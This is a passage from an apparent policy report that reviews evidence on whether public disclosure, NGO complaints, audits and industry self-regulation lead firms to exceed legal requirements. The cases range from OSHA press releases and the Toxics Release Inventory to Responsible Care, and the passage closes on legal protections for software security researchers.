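*Does Citizen Participation Affect Environmental Governance in China?*, a summary from Stanford University's SCCEI, suggests that the complaints also deterred firms that nobody had targeted. The results for control firms do not establish this, because they show only that untargeted firms did not get worse. The trial also had no cities without complaints for comparison.

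The city ratings provide better evidence of spillover. When cities were rated publicly, unrated cities in the same province improved their disclosure almost as much. Anderson and colleagues suggest that officials may have expected their own city to be next, or that provincial governments put pressure on every city. They suspect that fear of punishment was the main cause, which would mean that good practice can spread without officials coming to believe in it. All 20 city officials they interviewed mentioned directives from higher levels of government, while only eight knew of the rating.

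None of the trials followed its subjects for long after the scrutiny stopped. The Chinese complaint results cover only the eight months when volunteers were filing complaints. The effect on the cities lasted into a second year, but the institute published new ratings that year. In Gujarat, researchers measured pollution about six months after the auditors' last visits, but the regulator had only recently received the final reports, which were due in February 2011, so plants could still expect penalties.

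The trials also provide no direct evidence that norms changed, because the researchers measured emissions, reports and published information but did not test whether managers had changed their minds about what precautions a responsible firm should take. Following the Chinese firms for another year without complaints would have shown whether they kept their equipment running.

### Why a weak regulator can cancel the effect

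Anderson and colleagues use a simple model to explain how an NGO can make a government's orders more effective. A central government decides whether to check, at cost *c*, that a city has obeyed a rule. A violation causes public discontent, which is a loss of *δ* to the government, and enforcement recovers a share *e* of that loss. If the city breaks the rule with probability *p*, a check recovers *peδ* on average. The government is indifferent between checking and not checking when this equals *c*, which gives *p = c/(eδ)*. In equilibrium, cities break the rule with this probability, because the government would always check if they broke it more often and never check if they broke it less often.

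Suppose a violation costs the government 100, enforcement recovers half of that, and a check costs 20. Cities then break the rule 40% of the time. If an NGO's published ratings halve the cost of checking, violations fall to 20%. But if enforcement can recover only 5% of the loss, a check brings in at most 5 and costs 10, so the government never checks and cities ignore the rule despite the NGO's ratings. Cities also ignore the rule if the penalty is smaller than what they gain by breaking it. In this model, cities have no reason to do more than the rule requires, because the government punishes only violations.

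Outside information can still help an authority that wants to act but does not know where the problems are. The 2035 Initiative's *Citizen monitoring in China improves local water quality* reports that NGOs can help clean up badly polluted waterways by sharing their results with local governments. Information is less useful to an authority that lacks the power, staff or will to punish anyone. Chinese regulators answered Weibo posts partly because they feared unrest, and regulators without that fear might have ignored the posts.

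The regulator in the Gujarat trial could penalize plants severely. In the year before the trial began, about 10% of the plants in the sample had their utilities cut off at least once. Yet the regulator had made little use of audits. According to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016), manufacturers complained that it had never acted on the reports. In 2010, during the trial, the High Court ordered it to do so. The order covered both groups of plants, so it does not undermine the comparison, but it may have given plants more reason to fear an accurate report.

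Later adoption of the scheme was limited. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that Gujarat introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015 but had not introduced on-site rechecks by 2019. Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar schemes but kept their existing rules, which let firms certify their own compliance.

*Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report by India's national auditor (CAG), examined the Gujarat audits of 26 large industrial units. Only six of the audit reports calculated the unit's total air emissions, and five of those got it wrong. The regulator had not asked the auditors for the missing figures. The state had abolished 223 of the regulator's posts in 2018 while its workload was growing, and another 105 were vacant in March 2021. CAG did not measure whether false reports had become common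 again, but even an honest audit puts little pressure on a plant if nobody acts on the report.

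## Natural experiments after laws and agencies made conduct public

In the Chinese and Indian trials, a lottery determined which factories outsiders would examine. Legislatures almost never use lotteries to decide which firms a law covers, so most evidence about disclosure laws comes from *natural experiments*, in which a rule made for other reasons happens to divide similar firms into two groups.

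A cutoff for publicising fines can help show whether publicity changes companies' behaviour. Suppose an agency publicises every safety fine of $40,000 or more. A factory fined $41,000 is probably about as dangerous as one fined $39,000, because an inspector's judgement about a single hazard could account for the difference in fines. Only the first fine is publicised, so if the two factories later behave differently, or their neighbours do, publicity is the likely cause. The method is unreliable if companies or inspectors can push fines to one side of the cutoff, and it provides little evidence about firms whose fines were far from it.

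When states adopt a law at different times, researchers can also estimate its effect by comparing them, even though no lottery decided which states adopted it first. If pollution falls from 100 to 80 in a state that has just adopted a disclosure law, and from 100 to 90 over the same years in a state that hasn't, the best estimate is that the law reduced pollution by 10, not 20. This assumes that pollution would have fallen by the same amount in both states without the law. The assumption fails if, for example, the first state also tightened its pollution limits in the same year.

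### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety agency, told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine above a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in three. The releases named the employer, described the violations and went to local newspapers and trade publications. OSHA didn't announce the cutoff, so employers had little chance to bargain their fines down to just below it. Although the policy was OSHA's choice rather than a scrutiny right, it gave outsiders the kind of information that such a right would.

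*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the cutoff to study other employers in the same sector near the fined workplace. In the three years after a fine just above the cutoff, inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per visit at workplaces within 5 kilometres than they did near workplaces fined just below it. This difference understates the effect of a press release, because OSHA's offices followed the rule loosely and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a release by only 24 percentage points. Johnson therefore divides 0.40 by 0.24 to estimate that each release led to about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection, a 73% drop from the usual 2.3.

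The effect shrank with distance, to about 30% for all workplaces within 50 kilometres, and was still present in the third year. In a 2017 draft, Johnson found no improvement in other sectors at any distance. He also found that before 2009, when only two regions used a $40,000 cutoff, neighbours improved after fines above that amount only in those regions, so the size of the fine does not explain the result.

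Injuries seem to have fallen too, but it is unclear by how much. The draft reports that a fine above the cutoff led to 47% fewer inspections prompted by serious accidents at nearby workplaces. If we adjust that number for the loose cutoff as before, each release would have prevented more accidents than would otherwise have happened, so the true effect must be smaller.

Johnson's best-known estimate is that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to match the effect of a single press release. Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* gives the figures behind it. In the three years after a release, OSHA carries out about 311 inspections of workplaces in the same industry within 50 kilometres and finds about 30% fewer violations. An ordinary inspection leads to 48% fewer violations at the next inspection of the same workplace. If 311 workplaces each improve by 30%, the total improvement equals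 that from about 194 ordinary inspections (311 × 30 ÷ 48). Rounding in these figures may explain the gap between 194 and 210.

A release clearly did far more than one inspection, but the figure of 210 is rough and depends heavily on what one counts. The 2017 draft included only the 20 or so inspections within 5 kilometres and gave a figure of "at least 40". The 30% estimate also has a wide margin of error, from roughly 8% to 52%, which by the same arithmetic gives a range of 50 to 340 inspections. For an ordinary inspection, the comparison includes only the improvement at the workplace inspected, although a fine might worry the neighbours even without publicity. On the other hand, it leaves out neighbours that nobody inspected, which may also have improved after a release.

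Johnson suggests that employers feared their own workers might read about a dangerous plant nearby and demand better conditions or leave. A release cut violations within 10 kilometres by about 75% in counties where unions were relatively common, but had no effect where they were rare. Johnson found the same contrast between states with and without "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by letting workers they represent decline to pay dues. Employers without a union may also improve conditions, to keep unions out.

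But places with strong unions differ in other ways, and workers were not the only audience for the releases. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy describes a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after an OSHA release. Managers may also have learned from the releases what inspectors look for, in which case they should mainly have fixed the kinds of violation found at the publicised workplace. Some learning probably did take place, since those kinds of violation fell by 25% at workplaces near one fined above the cutoff, while all others fell by only 15%. Both groups fell by the same number, 0.22 per inspection, which seems to count against learning, but the publicised kinds were rarer to begin with.

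The violation counts included only breaches of existing rules. OSHA's records can show a workplace going from four violations to none, but not a workplace installing a guard that no rule requires. The releases were also limited as a tool for compliance. Edwin Foulke, a former head of OSHA, pointed out to Safety+Health that an employer with a hundred minor violations and a small fine would never get one.

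OSHA's leaders could also stop issuing the press releases whenever they wished. The Trump administration discontinued the policy in 2017, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). Humber (2025), in *When OSHA stops talking, workers pay the price*, noted that the agency's press page showed no new releases after 16 January 2025, though OSHA's *News Releases* (2026) again named employers in July and August 2026. Johnson's inspection data end in 2013, so they cannot show whether workplaces relapsed when the releases stopped.

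### Reports to water customers and mine investors

Under amendments Congress passed in 1996, community drinking water systems have had to produce an annual report for their customers that lists violations and any contaminants detected, including those within legal limits. Systems serving at least 10,000 people had to mail it. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, compared 517 Massachusetts systems between 1990 and 2003 and found that those required to mail reports reduced total violations by 30% to 44% and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

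*Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022) extended the earlier Massachusetts work to 46,900 water systems across the country. Systems with 500 or fewer customers had to supply a report only on request, so they served as the comparison group. Publishing a report reduced health violations by about 33%, and the effect was stable from 1998 to 2001. Mailing the report, which had seemed effective in Massachusetts, had no clear additional effect.

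The national result disappeared when the researchers excluded systems with more than 10,000 customers and controlled more flexibly for system size, so small suppliers may have responded very little. The violation data are also incomplete, because states reported only about 76% of health violations to the federal database and suppliers can time their samples to avoid finding a problem. Bennear had found evidence of this kind of timing in earlier work on Massachusetts.

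The researchers also changed their minds about why the reports worked. In *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, Bennear and Olmstead thought political pressure from customers was the likelier explanation, since suppliers already measured their water and would learn nothing new from a report. In the national data, however, suppliers' response did not vary consistently with customers' income, race or politics, and Baker and colleagues came to favour the explanation that operators had improved how they ran their systems. Such improvements would be closer to a changed norm, because better routines can outlast public attention. But the evidence is indirect, and county averages describe a water system's customers only crudely.

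The national study cannot show whether suppliers made water cleaner when it already met legal limits, because the federal data record violations, not concentrations. With concentration data, the reports could have provided a good test of whether scrutiny leads suppliers to do more than the law requires, since a household that learned of a contaminant at 80% of its legal limit might have pressed its supplier to reduce it.

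Mining provides a purer test of publicity because the safety information was already public. The American mine safety regulator had long posted each mine's citations on its website. From 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act also required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include safety records in their financial reports. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners were not registered. Citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, while labour productivity fell by about 0.9%. The fall in productivity makes it less likely that the mines changed only their paperwork.

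Christensen and colleagues suggest that the law worked partly through investors' reactions, since a fund manager who would never search a regulator's website may still read a company's annual report. However, three months before Congress passed the law, an explosion in April 2010 killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, which belonged to a listed company. The comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced all mines equally, but not of any extra attention that regulators or managers gave to listed companies after the disaster. Citations, like OSHA violations, record breaches of existing rules. Injuries can happen without a breach, but owners could have prevented them simply by complying more often.

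### Fracking, where some of the conduct was legal

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, forces water, sand and chemicals into rock to release oil or gas. In 2005, Congress exempted most fracking fluids from federal rules on underground injection, so companies had wide freedom to choose their chemicals. Starting with Wyoming in 2010, states required operators to disclose the chemicals used in each well. Because states did this in different years, researchers can compare those that already required disclosure with those that did not yet.

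Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2023), in *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure*, found lower concentrations of bromide, chloride and other salts that rise to the surface with fracking wastewater in rivers and streams after disclosure became compulsory. A small part of the improvement came from less drilling, but most came from cleaner operation. Companies spilled less fluid and wastewater, polluted less for each unit of oil or gas, and used fewer hazardous chemicals.

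The change in chemicals is the most direct evidence on whether companies go beyond the law, because operators gave up substances they could generally have kept using. Preventing spills is closer to compliance. An advantage of the water results is that they come from independent monitoring rather than the companies' own reports.

However, operators could withhold some ingredients as trade secrets, so part of the apparent fall in hazardous chemicals may reflect what they chose to reveal. States were also tightening other rules on wells and wastewater at the same time, and companies that expected a ban on a chemical had reason to drop it early. Bonetti and colleagues attribute the improvement to public pressure, and find that disclosure helped local campaigns to organise. Those campaigns sought new laws as well as better conduct, so it is difficult to tell whether companies improved voluntarily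 or because they expected new rules.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

The longest record of disclosure about lawful conduct began after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Two years later Congress required American manufacturers to report their annual releases of each of more than 300 listed chemicals. In 1989 the government published the first figures, which covered 1987, as the Toxics Release Inventory. The reporting law did not limit emissions, and few other laws did. In the two decades before 1990, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set national standards for only seven hazardous air pollutants.

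Some companies acted before the public had seen the data. In 1988, for example, the chemical company Monsanto pledged to cut its toxic air emissions by 90% by the end of 1992, which no law required. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that publicly traded companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the 40 firms whose share prices fell most later reduced their emissions more than others in their industries. Across all reporting plants, releases of the chemicals originally listed fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999.

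It is doubtful that those reductions were real or that the inventory caused them. If both were true, the reductions would be the best evidence in this group that scrutiny leads firms to do more than the law requires.

Nobody had collected comparable figures before the inventory, so there is no earlier trend for comparison. There is also no natural control group, because the law covered all large manufacturers at once. Konar and Cohen's comparison between firms helps, but a company that shocked investors may have had an unusually bad first year and improved anyway.

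Other laws were changing too. In 1990 Congress listed 189 hazardous air pollutants for future regulation, and offered plants six extra years to meet the new standards if they first cut their emissions by 90%. It also ordered a phase-out of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including 1,1,1-trichloroethane, a widely used solvent in the inventory. Much of what looked voluntary in the early 1990s was therefore companies complying with the law or preparing for future rules. Monsanto made its pledge before the 1990 law, but its managers could have expected stricter rules.

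Some reported reductions did not reflect real ones. Plants may estimate their releases, so a new formula can lower the total without any change in the factory. Natan and Miller (1998), in *Are Toxics Release Inventory Reductions Real?*, found that some plants reported large cuts in waste because managers had relabelled recycling as part of production, and so no longer had to report it. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared plants' reports with readings from EPA air monitors and found that air quality did not always improve as much as the reports implied.

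Reporting thresholds cause a less obvious error. Bennear (2008) examined it in *What Do We Really Know*, using data from a similar Massachusetts programme. Suppose plants must report a solvent only if they use more than 10,000 pounds of it a year. A plant that uses 10,100 pounds and releases 4,000 reports the 4,000. If it uses 9,900 pounds the next year and releases 3,920, it reports nothing. The public record shows a fall of 4,000 pounds, although releases fell by only 80.

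Real reductions can also mislead because the inventory counts pounds. A plant can lower its total by replacing a large amount of a mild chemical with a small amount of a very toxic one, or by switching to a chemical that isn't on the list. As restrictions on older solvents tightened, some users moved to 1-bromopropane, a likely carcinogen that plants did not have to report until 2016. The inventory was not the main cause of that switch, but for years the switch would have lowered a plant's reported total.

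Even with these problems, the inventory deserves more weight on the main question than the OSHA study, though the OSHA study has a much stronger design. Johnson shows convincingly that publicity makes firms break fewer rules, but this is little evidence of what they do once they comply. The reactions of Monsanto and investors suggest that figures about legal pollution can embarrass a company into acting. We can't tell from the totals how much of the later decline came from that embarrassment.

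### Who used the information and who responded

| Case | Who could use the information | Was the conduct already illegal? | Did unexamined firms change? | How long did the effect last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA press releases | Workers, unions, customers, local press | Yes | Yes, nearby firms in the same sector | At least three years |
| Drinking-water reports | Customers and local voters | Yes, for the violations studied | Not tested | Stable from 1998 to 2001 |
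| Mine safety in financial reports | Investors, who could already find the records elsewhere | Yes for citations; not always for injuries | Not tested | For the first years after 2010 |
| Fracking disclosure | Residents, campaigners, local press | Partly; many chemicals were legal, many spills were not | Not tested | For the years studied after each state's law |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Anyone, including investors and campaigners | Often not | Unknown, since plants below the thresholds do not report | Reported releases kept falling through the 1990s, but for several reasons |

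The last column mostly measures how firms behaved while the pressure continued. The four disclosure laws stayed in force throughout the periods studied, so improvements may have lasted because managers had adopted a new standard or because they still expected people to read the next report. Equipment could also explain it, since a water supplier that has paid for better treatment may keep running it whatever its managers believe.

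Only Johnson tested spillover directly, and the neighbours in that study had reason to think they might be next. The water, mining and fracking studies used firms outside the disclosure rule as the comparison group. If some of those firms copied the ones that had to disclose, the measured effect would have been smaller. These studies may therefore understate the effect of disclosure, but they cannot show that good practice spread.

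## Case studies of industries that did more than the law required

Most studies of disclosure laws rely on violation records, which leave out precautions that no rule requires. Researchers who visit companies can ask about those precautions, but they can visit only a few companies, rarely have a comparison group, and depend partly on what managers say about their own motives.

### Pulp mills and their neighbours

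Pulp mills, which turn wood into the raw material for paper, smell and give off large plumes of steam. Those that bleach with chlorine also release dioxins, toxic chemicals that build up in the food chain. In *Social License and Environment Protection*, Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002) asked why some mills did more about these problems than the law required. They held roughly 70 interviews about 14 mills in Australia, New Zealand, British Columbia, and the US states of Washington and Georgia. They chose mills with the same basic technology, so it could not explain the differences between them.

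The researchers did not choose the mills at random, because they wanted some with outstanding reputations and some without. They picked three for excellence, two for being average or worse, one because its owner ran two others in the study, and eight because of their location.

Nine of the mills, those in the United States and Canada, discharged an average of 37% of the water pollution their permits allowed. This figure covers biochemical oxygen demand and suspended solids in 1998 and 1999. One mill used 85% of its allowance for oxygen demand, and another used 18%.

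The researchers attribute part of the unused 63% to margins of safety, such as spare treatment capacity for breakdowns. A companion article, *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton, 2003), also reports that mills made many of their major investments in response to rules that were pending or that managers expected. Because of these safety margins and this anticipatory adoption, the unused 63% should not be treated as voluntary effort.

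The clearest examples of mills doing more than the law required dealt with things that people nearby could smell or see. One mill spent $13 million on an odour-control system that the law did not require. It had been receiving 300 to 350 complaints a year, and had received about 50 so far in the year of the interview. A manager in Georgia said the company had decided not to fight residents over the colour of its waste water, which its permit did not cover.

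Gunningham and colleagues explain this conduct by saying that a mill needs three "licences" to operate. The legal licence consists of permits and regulations, the economic licence is the need to satisfy investors and customers, and the *social licence* is acceptance by local communities and the wider public. Nobody can enforce a social licence directly, so critics work through the other two, by organising boycotts that threaten sales or by lobbying regulators and going to court.

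Legal rights gave these critics much of their strength. New Zealand's Resource Management Act let individuals challenge changes to a mill's permit. One mill faced 169 submissions in 1994–95, and 32 people spoke at the public hearings. Objectors could delay new equipment for years, and managers said this had made them much more responsive to residents. British Columbia's government published a scorecard of mills' environmental records, and managers there found the public less forgiving than the regulator.

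A lawsuit could push a company past the legal minimum. In 1989 the Surfrider Foundation, an environmental group, sued the owner of a mill in Samoa, California, which was not one of the 14 mills, for repeatedly breaking its discharge limits. The Environmental Protection Agency joined the case. In a 1991 settlement, the company agreed to install the country's first completely chlorine-free bleaching system, which went well beyond what American law required at the time. The change was hardly voluntary, though, because the company agreed to it to settle a lawsuit and could expect stricter rules later in the decade.

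The two New Zealand mills discharged more suspended solids than any of the other ten for which the researchers had data, so the pollution figures do not show that stronger rights produced cleaner mills. One of these mills had answered a Greenpeace campaign with court injunctions and a publicity campaign of its own. Both may have improved after the act gave residents new rights, but we cannot tell because the figures are only from the late 1990s.

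The researchers could not quantify social pressure because activists' demands varied from mill to mill, managers negotiated and sometimes reshaped those demands, and the strength of the pressure depended partly on how managers interpreted it. The evidence that social pressure mattered is therefore qualitative, and the best of it comes from two mills in Washington state that Kagan and colleagues call TS and JF. The same agencies enforced the same laws at both. TS stood on the waterfront of a fairly large city, in view of office workers and several environmental groups, while JF was the main employer in a small, remote town. JF discharged 3.7 times as much oxygen-demanding waste a day, though its owner was the larger company and had healthy profits.

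That comparison has two weaknesses. JF also ran a second, much dirtier production process, so the researchers had to estimate what the mill would have discharged without that process. The mills also had different kinds of managers, and TS became open to activists only after its management changed. Across the sample, the researchers' ratings of managers' commitment to the environment predicted pollution better than jurisdiction did, with a correlation of 0.76 for oxygen demand. They assigned the ratings before analysing the pollution data, which reduces the risk of bias, but the lowest category in that comparison contained only JF.

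The lagging mills caught up, though largely because of the law. In 1991 the 14 comparable mills in British Columbia released between 0.6 and 6 kilograms of chlorinated compounds per ton of pulp, and by 1998 the range was 0.2 to 0.7. Greenpeace had campaigned hard on the issue, and in 1991 the province ordered mills to eliminate these discharges by the end of 2002.

One Canadian mill went much further, investing $1 billion in new facilities and starting to make pulp without chlorine. The paper was cream-coloured and cost more, customers would not pay extra, and the mill went back to using some chlorine. Few mills copied it, and managers at other mills described it as a failed experiment.

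### Nuclear operators and their shared fate

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of specialists, some from other utilities, to inspect its members' plants. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees credits INPO with much of the improvement in nuclear safety since the accident.

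The book's title echoes a remark by INPO's founding chairman that each licence holder was a hostage of every other. After Three Mile Island, investors marked down electric utilities in general. A second accident anywhere could have brought harsher regulation or public rejection of the whole industry, so even a well-run utility had a selfish reason to care about a badly run one.

INPO grades each plant, and chief executives learn one another's grades at a closed meeting. A poor grade embarrasses the executive and can raise the plant's insurance premium. Its strongest sanction is to report a plant to the government. According to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), INPO had twice taken its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which ordered a shutdown in one case. It also helped that the industry had few companies and that regulation limited competition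 between them, so a utility that spent more on safety was less likely to lose business to a cheaper rival.

Outsiders had no right to see the reports of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). When a public interest group requested them from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) under the Freedom of Information Act, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could keep them confidential. The nuclear case therefore shows what companies can do when they scrutinise each other with a regulator's backing. It is weak evidence about scrutiny rights, except that it shows public access is not always necessary for companies to do more than the law requires.

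Rees describes changes in how people ran the plants, not only in written policy. It is harder to say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because the whole industry joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. It is also unclear how far its standards exceeded what the law would otherwise have demanded. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a critical report by a watchdog group, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the commission had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. If so, some of INPO's standards went beyond the law only because the regulator had held back from writing its own rules.

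Not every lagging plant followed the industry's leaders. INPO had been inspecting plants for more than two decades when, in 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking coolant had eaten through nearly six inches of the reactor vessel's metal head, leaving a layer about a quarter of an inch thick. Lochbaum (2017) writes that managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection because of the cost and the pressure to restart the reactor.

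### Responsible Care before and after outside checks

The Bhopal disaster gave American chemical companies a similar problem, and in the late 1980s their main trade association required its members to adopt a programme called Responsible Care. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. In principle, a company could satisfy the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, and by 2000 the association had not expelled any member for failing to meet the codes.

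King and Lenox tested the programme with data from the Toxics Release Inventory, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business. In a simpler analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. When they controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but they still found no sign that membership helped.

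The second result is less informative than it looks, because that method relies only on companies that joined or left during the study, and few did. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used a different approach on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. If local officials in New Jersey put pressure on a company's plant there, the company has more reason to join Responsible Care. Joining also makes its Louisiana plant a member, even though nobody has put pressure on that plant. The study compared plants like the one in Louisiana with similar plants outside the programme, which let it separate the effect of membership from a company's reasons for joining. It estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution intensity by about 15%.

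The method assumes that the company does not transfer cleaner technology from New Jersey to Louisiana. If it did, the study would make Responsible Care look better than it was, so such transfers could not explain the bad result.

The programme may have done more to prevent accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction. A second method, matching members with similar non-members, gave only 0.66. The larger estimate relies on the assumption that regulatory pressure over pollution leads companies to join but does not itself prevent accidents. That assumption is doubtful, because managers who overhaul a plant to satisfy a pollution inspector may also make it safer.

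In 2002 the trade association decided to require certification by outside auditors. Phillips, who managed the programme, explained in a 2006 article that progress had levelled off in some areas and that critics wanted independent oversight. Legal requirements had also expanded. The association estimated that 87% of Responsible Care went beyond them in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002. Companies could therefore have kept all their original promises while doing much less that the law didn't already require.

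Two studies compared members with non-members before and after certification became mandatory in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities.

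One likely reason is that the auditors certified management systems. They checked whether a company had procedures for setting goals, training staff and investigating incidents, but a plant can have all of these without polluting less. In the Gujarat trial, by contrast, auditors measured pollution directly and reported it to a regulator that could close the plant. The American Chemistry Council, the trade association's current name, says in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without figures for non-members, we cannot tell whether the programme contributed to that cut.

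Responsible Care protected the chemical industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King measured how an accident at one chemical company affected the share prices of others in the same line of business. The average accident lowered the others' value by about 0.3% before Bhopal and 1.1% in the years after it. Once Responsible Care began, the loss became negligible, and non-members benefited as much as members.

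This may help explain why the programme survived without reducing pollution. Shared fate gives companies a reason to restrain their worst performers, but they can also escape it by persuading the public to worry less. King and Lenox make this point about trade associations in general, which can try to change how people see a problem instead of fixing it. But if members really did have fewer accidents, investors were partly justified in being calmer.

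Outsiders had a legal right to the emissions data, so researchers could show that the codes were not working. Outsiders had no comparable right to examine how companies applied the codes. According to The Online Gadfly's *Environmental Ethics*, the industry abolished the programme's public advisory panel in 2000 and a short-lived successor in 2006.

Companies outside Responsible Care began to improve faster after 1990, while members kept to their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention towards non-members, but the 1990 law on hazardous air pollutants could have had the same effect. Lenox told The Duke Chronicle in 2002 that the industry as a whole had become cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

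### Drug companies and their scores

A drug company goes beyond American law when it shares detailed data on each participant in its trials with outside researchers, who can use the data to check its claims. The law requires companies to register many trials and publish summary results, but not to share participants' data with outside researchers.

The Good Pharma Scorecard, a project of the non-profit Bioethics International, ranks pharmaceutical companies on how they share clinical trial data and report results. Miller, Ross and colleagues (2019), in *Sharing of clinical trial data and results reporting practices among large pharmaceutical companies*, showed large companies their scores and gave them a chance to improve before publication. Three companies changed their policies. The share of companies that fully met the data-sharing standard rose from 25% to 33%, and the median score rose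 from 63% to 80%.

The scorers had no right to see participants' data or to make a company answer their questions, but they relied on the public trial registry and government drug-approval documents, so part of their evidence was public because of disclosure law. It also helped that the standard was specific enough for a company to see exactly which commitment it lacked, such as a deadline for sharing data. The company could often fix the problem by rewriting a policy.

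The study measured the change in policies soon after companies saw their scores, and a company can promise prompt access long before any scientist asks for data. The study had no comparison group of unscored companies, so some of the three might have changed their policies anyway. Two thirds of the companies still fell short of the full standard when the scores were published.

### Whether researchers picked the successes

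Scholars may be drawn to industries where voluntary effort succeeded, which would make it look more common than it is. Kagan and colleagues warn that most detailed case studies of environmental management are success stories, and that it would be dangerous to generalise from them. They partly avoided this problem by choosing most of their mills without regard to reputation. But they picked the pulp industry partly because people watched it closely, and every mill had to agree to take part. They found no mill that systematically evaded the law, though they note that laggards tend to refuse access to researchers.

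The industries are also unusual. Nash surveyed the environmental codes of American trade associations and concludes that such codes have emerged only in industries that people see as untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe. The nuclear and chemical cases both began with an internationally known disaster, so we can learn little from them about industries that have not yet alarmed the public.

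Well-known programmes did not always produce good results, however. Chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of Responsible Care by 2000, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, and other industries had modelled programmes on it. Researchers studied it because it was the leading example of its kind, and most of what they found about pollution was disappointing. Their studies deserve more weight than the nuclear case because the researchers could compare members with non-members.

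The pulp-mill research also includes cases where outside pressure failed. One Canadian mill left unsightly waste drying on a riverbank despite strong criticism from a local group. The regulator agreed with the company that the environmental harm was minimal, and the company was confident that residents lacked the political influence, legal power or scientific evidence to hurt it. In earlier research, Gunningham had studied an asbestos mine where dust far exceeded the legal limit. Workers and residents complained, but the regulators were close to the company and warned it before inspections, so both could ignore the complaints. In both cases, the critics had no way to impose consequences on the company for ignoring them.

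## How legal protection for security researchers affected software companies

A security researcher has more leverage over a company than the asbestos mine's neighbours had, because anyone who finds a flaw in a product can publish it, and criminals may then use it against the company's customers. Software companies often threatened these researchers with legal action. Many now publish a *vulnerability disclosure policy*, a procedure for accepting reports of flaws from outsiders, and some run *bug bounties*, which pay for the reports. American officials have also removed part of the legal risk to researchers. Software is probably the closest precedent for AI, because both change quickly and only specialists can inspect them.

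### From lawsuits to rewards

Two American laws created most of the legal risk for security researchers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 allows criminal charges and lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. Software counts as a copyrighted work, so researchers could face a lawsuit for inspecting the code in a device they owned. In 2001 the recording industry threatened Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, with legal action over a paper on defeating copy protection for digital music. Felten's team withdrew the paper from one conference and presented it at another a few months later.

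The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from Section 1201 every three years. In 2015 the Librarian exempted good-faith security research on consumer devices, voting machines, cars and some medical devices, but delayed the exemption by a year for everything except voting machines. The 2018 version dropped the list of devices. Under the 2021 version, researchers no longer lost protection for breaking some other law. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), officials intend to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices.

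In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 for good-faith security research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) quotes the department's definition, which covers testing done solely to find or fix a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to improve security. Companies can still sue researchers, and the department could withdraw the policy.

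Companies were paying for reports of software flaws well before the exemption and the charging policy, so these cannot explain why the practice began, although they may have helped it spread. Netscape offered a bounty for flaws in its web browser in 1995, Google began paying for flaws in 2010 and Microsoft in 2013. In 2022 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, introduced a standard promise not to sue good-faith researchers for its customers to adopt, though no law required them to make one.

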